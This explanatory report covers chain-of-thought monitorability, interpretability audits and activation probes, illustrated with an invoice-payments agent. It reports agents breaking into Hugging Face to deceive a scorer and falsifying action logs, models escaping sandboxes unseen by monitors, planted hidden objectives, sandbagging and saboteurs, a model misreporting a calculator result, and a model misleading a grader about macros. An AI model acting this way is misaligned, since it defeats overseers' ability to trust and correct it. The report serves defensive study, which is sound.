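The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

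Reasoning text has been fairly useful for monitoring models. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and the leading models they tested were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

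Measurements from late 2026 support that warning, showing that models can now do more without writing anything down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues report that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text also reason better without written steps. Some architectural changes also improve this ability, and later training can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers more evidence that links better text prediction to reasoning without written steps, and asks all the leading labs to publish their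 figures.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

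According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model AISI had tested earlier managed problems estimated to take about six minutes. Deciding whether to pay an invoice is easier than solving either kind of problem, so an agent built on a model like this might make that decision without writing anything about it.

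Models' control over their own reasoning has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling it and considered this encouraging for monitoring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to sustain this across tens of thousands of words. AISI measured what models can do when instructed, and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

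Monitoring actions alone doesn't make up for the loss. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Conditions were harsh for the monitor because AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, though even that version refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

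### An incident where the reasoning helped

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

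OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the test's answers. The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Investigators could have learned from a network log which machines the agents reached, but little about why the agents broke in or how they viewed the attack.

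However, the transcripts weren't fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications to the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents rarely tried to alter their reasoning. The bookkeeping firm should therefore keep payment logs in a system the agent can't write to, and check the transcript against them.

Reading the reasoning as it appears also takes less work than most ways of studying a model, because the text already exists and another model can scan it. OpenAI had a monitoring system that did this, but it wasn't running at the time of the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate about its own product after the event, but it is believable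 because the agents discussed their plans so openly. An auditor who sees "reasoning monitoring" on a list of controls should ask to see it raise an alert on the system under audit.

### Who gets to read it

The bookkeeping firm can read its agent's raw reasoning if the model writes any and the firm's software saves it. The shop with the support assistant uses a hosted model, so it will probably get a summary at most. A summary may omit a detail an investigator needs, and nobody outside the provider can check it against the original.

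Providers have a commercial reason to withhold a model's raw reasoning text, because competitors could use it to train their own models, a practice called distillation. They also cite security. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. A deployer shouldn't count on a hosted provider handing over the raw text after an incident, and should get any promise of access into the contract beforehand.

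The shop can still ask whether its provider monitors the reasoning, who receives the alerts and what the provider's latest monitorability tests found. Some providers should already have answers. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that providers file such evaluations with the AI Office under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but this doesn't entitle a small online shop to a copy.

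### What an auditor can do with it

Reasoning text is a good source of leads. If the agent wrote "the note on page two asks for payment to a new account today" just before it sent the €9,200, the investigator knows which passage to delete first. The investigator still has to run the deletion test, because a model can mention something that did not affect what it did.

The text also helps an auditor put events in order and understand what the agent was apparently trying to do. If it conflicts with the bank's records of what happened, the auditor should rely on the records.

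A reason the model gives afterwards is weaker evidence of why it made a decision, and is mainly useful for suggesting something to test. A firm shouldn't give a customer that reason as the cause of a decision unless it has confirmed it in some other way, particularly where the law requires the true reasons.

An auditor can't accept either kind of text as proof that an influence was absent. If the stored reasoning never refers to the note on page two, the auditor can report that omission but can't report that the note had no effect, because the agent may have acted on it without mentioning it.

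## What inspecting a model's internals can show

If a line on page two of an invoice influenced the payments agent, it changed the agent's activations, whether or not the agent mentioned it. An auditor who could read those activations would no longer depend on the model's account. But the activations for one token at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, few of which mean anything alone. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a typical neuron, one of the model's internal units, performs many seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

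Researchers have built several tools that turn these numbers into something a person can read. All of them need access to activations, so the bookkeeping firm can use them on its agent, but the shop can't on its hosted assistant.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few reusable parts, called features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this as finding sparse, linear reconstructions. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes

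f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the feature strengths, pushes most of those strengths to zero, which leaves a short list of active features for a person to read.

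Suppose the payments agent's activations had only two numbers and the vector for some token were (3, 4). An SAE has the features "invoice", with direction (1, 0), "urgency", with direction (0, 1), and "changed bank details", with direction (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector exactly as 3 parts invoice and 4 parts urgency, or as 5 parts changed bank details. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours "changed bank details". The loss does not measure which description matches how the agent's later layers use the vector.

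Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To label feature 8,141, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. If they all mention a supplier's new bank account, "changed bank details" is a reasonable guess, but the evidence so far is only a correlation.

The researcher can test the label by changing the strength of the feature and letting the model continue. If the label is right, weakening the feature should make the agent treat a new account as an old one, and strengthening it should make the agent query an account that hasn't changed. The researcher should also change the activations by the same amount in a random direction, since any large change can alter the output. An auditor who receives a list of labelled features should ask for the results of these tests.

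SAEs are expensive to train. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of a full set has limited research outside industry, and they released ready-made SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The bookkeeping firm could start with such a set if one exists for its model. But fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the firm would need to check how well the SAEs still reconstruct them.

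### Tracing one answer through the model

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have first identified Texas as the state.

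The researchers built a replacement model, using 30 million easier-to-interpret features in place of the original neurons. They added an error term, which nobody can interpret, to cover the differences between the two models. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, removed those with little effect and grouped the rest by meaning. In the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker path leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

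Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found a very similar circuit in the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. It also describes a way to automate the grouping and labelling people had done by hand.

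Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually gets the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the time to validate it. The firm could spend that time on a disputed €9,200 payment but not on every invoice.

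A worse problem for investigating prompt injection is that the method copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Attention is how text from page two reaches the payment request, so a graph might show that the hidden line mattered without showing why the agent picked it out, which is often what the investigator wants to know.

A graph can also predict the right answer while showing the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of replacement Lindsey and colleagues used, in a toy model whose computation the researchers knew. The replacement sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the sparsity penalty encouraged this, much as it favoured the shorter description of (3, 4). The paper reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. An auditor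 should therefore give little weight to a graph that nobody has tested on the original model.

### Descriptions in words

Newer tools describe activations in sentences rather than as features. The most developed is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It has two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor uses only that description to estimate the original vector. Training rewards descriptions that make the estimate more accurate.

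The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average vector)

The finished tools' descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variation. The missing 20% to 40% could include the part an auditor needs.

This training doesn't reward truth directly, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for statements about the input, because a statement about the model, such as "the model suspects fraud", can't be checked against the text.

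Activation oracles are a related tool, trained to answer questions about an activation vector. An auditor can use them to ask about one property, but the question can suggest the answer. When researchers tested oracles they had trained, simple rewordings shifted scores by as much as 10%, and some oracles gave confident but made-up answers.

The bookkeeping firm might not have to train its own tool, because Anthropic's team released trained versions for popular open models. The team found that these tools also worked well on fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after a preliminary round of training. Running one is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector it describes. The researchers find it impractical to run the tool on every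 token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the firm would have to choose a few places to look, such as the tokens just before the account number.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

To test whether any of these tools helps an auditor, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask people who don't know it to find it. In the best-known audit of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. For example, the model recommended chocolate in recipes where it made no sense because, according to the invented study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

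Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One failed team is weak evidence that the lack of data caused the failure, but later repeats of the exercise also suggest that access to the data matters.

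In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data helped the agents most. The researchers had used this audit to develop the agents, so the figures may be too high.

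Those agents did well with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way of searching the training data. This is discouraging for the bookkeeping firm, because a ready-made SAE won't have been trained on whatever an insider added to the fine-tuning examples.

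The natural language autoencoder did better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on general text, without the invented documents, and agents that used it could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to recommend chocolate, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the recommendation described as a known reward model bias. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

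This is the strongest result so far for reading internals, but the researchers knew which layer to read, and a real auditor who didn't already know the secret wouldn't. They read a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Tools trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about the reward models behind them.

Based on these audits, the firm should first search its fine-tuning data for unfamiliar accounts and odd approvals. It already holds that data, so the search is cheaper than paying someone to read the model's activations.

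### Comparing the tools on 56 models

Testing on a single model can make a tool look better than it is if the tool happens to suit that model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

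An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
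| Making the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, although a hosted chat service may not allow all of them. They did better than ordinary chat only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts.

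White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, where the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. Steering models toward honesty hurt because it made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

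Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) made a clear difference. The model was biased against regulating AI, and the investigating agent found this in one run out of 16 by chatting and in eight with the SAE. But it found the bias in 15 with two of the black-box tools. In another case, the model's secret was that it cheated on programming tests. The SAE correctly pointed to programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Their agent was a small model by late 2026 standards, so a newer one might make better use of the same evidence.

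Results also vary with the secret. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent had 15 turns to find a bias planted in models that gave clinical answers, and each use of a white-box tool took two turns. All three white-box tools helped when the bias concerned race, but steering reduced the agent's recovery score by 0.21 when the bias concerned age.

Somebody planted the behaviour in all these targets on purpose, through narrow fine-tuning. Behaviour planted this way may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit in these audits carries over to naturally occurring behaviour. This objection is weaker than usual for the bookkeeping firm, because an insider who poisons its fine-tuning data would also be planting a narrow behaviour on purpose.

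### Accusing an innocent model

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. AISI's audit for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, also included models that didn't sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared two sandbagging models and three others, some with odd habits such as using double negatives. Another team then had 160 hours of working time to identify which models were sandbagging.

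The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labeling all three innocent models as sandbagging. Probes of the models' activations correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the models' odd habits. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved innocent models too.

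Anthropic had a better result with easier targets. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. This shows that the procedure can work from start to finish, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so they were easier to find than a careful saboteur would be.

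### What developers have found in their own models

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic has analyzed models' internals in the audits behind some of its system cards, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several findings from Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples and found them. The descriptions were useful here because they led to a cause that anyone with access to the training data could confirm.

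In another test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this account. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be ignoring a bank-details lookup and reporting that everything matched. The firm could catch that by comparing the agent's report with the lookup log, but it could not tell from the log why the report was wrong.

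Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a type of shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, and the program did not show its motive. A tool that describes the model's activations did provide evidence of motive, because its descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

The findings about tests may matter most to auditors, because a model's good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment if it recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of tests. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for ten of the sets, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They appeared in 4% of a sample of ordinary programming sessions. When the researchers made the tests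 more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed at the same level.

These percentages don't measure how suspicious the model was. On one test about blackmail, the tool found fewer signs of recognition than the model's text contained, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. They recommend using the measure to compare tests. A deployer could reasonably ask its provider for that comparison, since it affects how much weight to give the provider's other test results.

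### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs, which researchers had hoped would help detect danger as well as explain models. The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The SAEs did worse than simple probes trained directly on the activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement across many datasets. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results without them.

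These studies compared methods on questions the researchers had already chosen. Given labelled examples of harmful prompts, a probe can learn the distinction directly, so it doesn't need the SAE's general-purpose features. An SAE could still help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, although SAEs gave little benefit overall on AuditBench, where the agent didn't know either.

Since then, researchers have also questioned whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs against random baselines and on artificial data with known true features. An auditor can ask for a similar check. If features with random directions get labels that look just as convincing, the labels are poor evidence about the model.

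SAEs still have a role, though a smaller one. In the calculator case, an attribution graph built from SAE features supported an explanation from a natural language autoencoder. Using both is sensible because the autoencoder's description can include made-up details and an SAE feature can have the wrong label, but the two are less likely to be wrong in the same way. The firm would choose a probe if it needed to flag a known type of attack.

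### How much to rely on interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people can steer AI's development even though they can't stop it, and that they need to understand models before the models become too powerful. He hopes that looking inside a model could reveal deception and help prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of uses where a mistake would have serious consequences. Gülen (2025) reports in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Amodei set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

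The evidence published since then shows progress but falls well short of that goal. The best tool on AuditBench succeeded in 58% of runs, with ten guesses per run, and it didn't read the model's internals. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. Anthropic's work on describing internals in words is more encouraging, but nobody has published how often it misses a problem in a real model. Slow progress weakens any claim that a deployer can already rely on the results, but it doesn't refute Amodei's argument for investing more.

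Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in a personal capacity. He expects current research to produce no highly reliable way of checking the safety of superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other method. He once believed interpretability was the realistic path to high reliability, and still considers it worth investing in as one of several imperfect safeguards. He had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, but later acknowledged that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make a claim that strong.

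Nanda's prediction concerns systems far more capable than a payments agent, so results on today's models can't confirm or refute it, but they do fit his practical advice. Using SAEs, chatting with the model and examining its training data each revealed things that another method missed, and black-box methods often worked better. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar judgement about their own method. They warn of a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters for safety, and say that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

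Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Their case doesn't depend on interpretability tools alone, so AuditBench is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. With the weights, an auditor can also use gradients to build stronger attacks, or fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour that is normally hidden. With documents and training data, the auditor can examine how the developer made the model. The other audits support these parts of the argument, since training data helped most in the search for the hidden objective and fine-tuning worked best against sandbagging.

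*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Running the deployed system shows what it does, whereas documents might describe something else. The two papers are compatible. An auditor of the payments agent should always test it with fraudulent invoices, and should also use the weights and fine-tuning data because the firm has them.

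The shop's auditor has no such choice, and access may become more limited. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and model designs. The shop can ask whether someone with deeper access has audited the exact version it uses, and who paid for the audit.

### What an audit report could say today

An auditor could support a statement like this about the bookkeeping firm's agent: "We ran 400 test invoices through the fine-tuned model and described its activations at 20 tokens in each of the 12 most suspicious cases. In nine of the 12, the descriptions referred to an instruction on the second page. Removing that instruction stopped the payment in all nine." The auditor should also report the model version, the tool, the layer, and how they chose the invoices and tokens, so that another auditor can repeat the work.

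If the auditor found no hidden behaviour, it still could not conclude that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method detects hidden behaviour when it exists. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with its model, and assume that the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 87% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool did on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean result lowers the chance of tampering to 1.4%. If it detects 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. The firm doesn't know which detection rate is closer to the rate for its own model, or whether either applies.

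It could estimate the rate by having someone fine-tune copies of the model, plant a harmful habit in some of them and give them all to the auditor without saying which are which. If the auditor catches all of *n* planted habits, the lowest detection rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is

*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

In Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs, the auditor caught three out of three, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Catching ten out of ten would raise that minimum to 74%, and the auditor would need 59 out of 59 to raise it to 95%. With no false alarms on two harmless models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 78%. These limits apply only to habits similar to the planted ones, and a real attacker may choose something different.

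The report also has limited coverage, because the auditor in the example read only 240 tokens at one layer and each description left out part of the activation vector. Nobody yet knows how to calculate what share of the model's possible behavior is covered by 20 tokens from each of 12 invoices. The firm can still act on a positive finding by removing the suspicious text or training examples and testing whether the bad payments stop.

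## Activation probes as working security controls

A probe can score every invoice while the payments agent reads it, because it adds very little computation. An auditor who spends hours on 12 suspicious invoices can't check the thousands that arrive afterwards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recounts that probes began as a research tool for learning what information a model's activations contain. Google now runs them in Gemini to detect misuse. A probe is a security control if its alarm stops a harmful request, and it is the clearest example of one that came out of interpretability research.

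### From activations to a decision

A linear probe takes the activation vector h for a token and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the total into a score, p, between 0 and 1. Software compares p with a threshold and, if p is higher, blocks the request, escalates it for a closer check or logs it.

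Suppose h contained only the numbers 2 and −1, the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, and b was −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. A threshold of 0.8 would stop this invoice, but 0.9 would let it through.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard way to train a probe as logistic regression on one layer's activations, with labelled examples. The bookkeeping firm could plant harmless test instructions in copies of some old invoices, run those and ordinary invoices through its agent, and save the activations. Logistic regression would then adjust w and b until the doctored invoices scored high and the others low.

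The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones. Google's researchers included "hard negatives", which are innocent questions about cybersecurity that resemble requests for help with an attack. The firm's equivalent would be an honest supplier's letter announcing a new bank account. The firm would have many honest invoices and few real attacks, but this needn't prevent it from training a useful probe. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that when bad examples were very scarce in spam and honesty tasks, adding many good ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each.

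Labels cause another difficulty because a person or a model usually labels a whole conversation, while the probe has to score each token as it arrives, and a harmful conversation may open harmlessly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this in Anthropic's probes by averaging the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training and giving the most weight to places where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score without much penalty, and one odd token was less likely to set off an alarm.

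A probe needs little compute because the model has already computed the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues considered a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and about 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reported that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using six orders of magnitude less compute.

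### Anthropic's two-stage system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the purpose reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

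From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran this system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged requests may have deserved refusal, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange.

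Live traffic is unlabelled, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a system misses. Anthropic therefore had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability but no method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions.

Those results come from the two stages working together. On recorded attacks, the probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more scientific requests that were harmless. A deployer that used only the probe would therefore disrupt many chemists' legitimate work.

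### Google's probes on long and unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table compares a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

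| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, innocent security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
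| Missed attacks, several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, reworded by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because harmless tokens dominated the average. If 100 harmful tokens each score +5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the harmful part.

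Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score high. One linear probe that used the peak of a running average missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts is too high for automatic refusals on a popular service. Google's researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

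The last two rows of the table should worry a deployer more than the long prompts. The selected probe missed over 40% of the reworded attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the defence. A fraudster who can keep sending invoices and see which ones the firm pays can adapt in this way, so the firm would still need its payment limit and software that holds payments to new accounts.

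Newer work tries to make probes less dependent on their training examples. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes for malicious inputs to agents, always on a benchmark absent from their training. Following the input with a short instruction to classify it, then reading the activations at the end of that instruction, consistently improved detection. Instructions tailored to one benchmark did worse on other kinds of input, so the paper recommends broad instructions.

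### A probe for long agent sessions

The most detailed recent measurements come from the company Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for the company's Beam model. The probe is a small nonlinear network of about 350,000 parameters that carries information forward from token to token, so a score can reflect earlier events in the session. The researchers used language models to divide records of agents at work into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to label them. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks.

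They set the alarm threshold at two levels, chosen to flag at most 1% or 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set.

| Result on new data | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, main test | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, ordinary coding | 0.09% | 0.56% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 93.1% detection and 0.56% false alarms, even though the two figures come from different traffic. On the main test, which contained the harmful chunks, the same setting flagged nearly ten times as many harmless sessions. An auditor should ask for both error rates on the same traffic, preferably the deployer's own.

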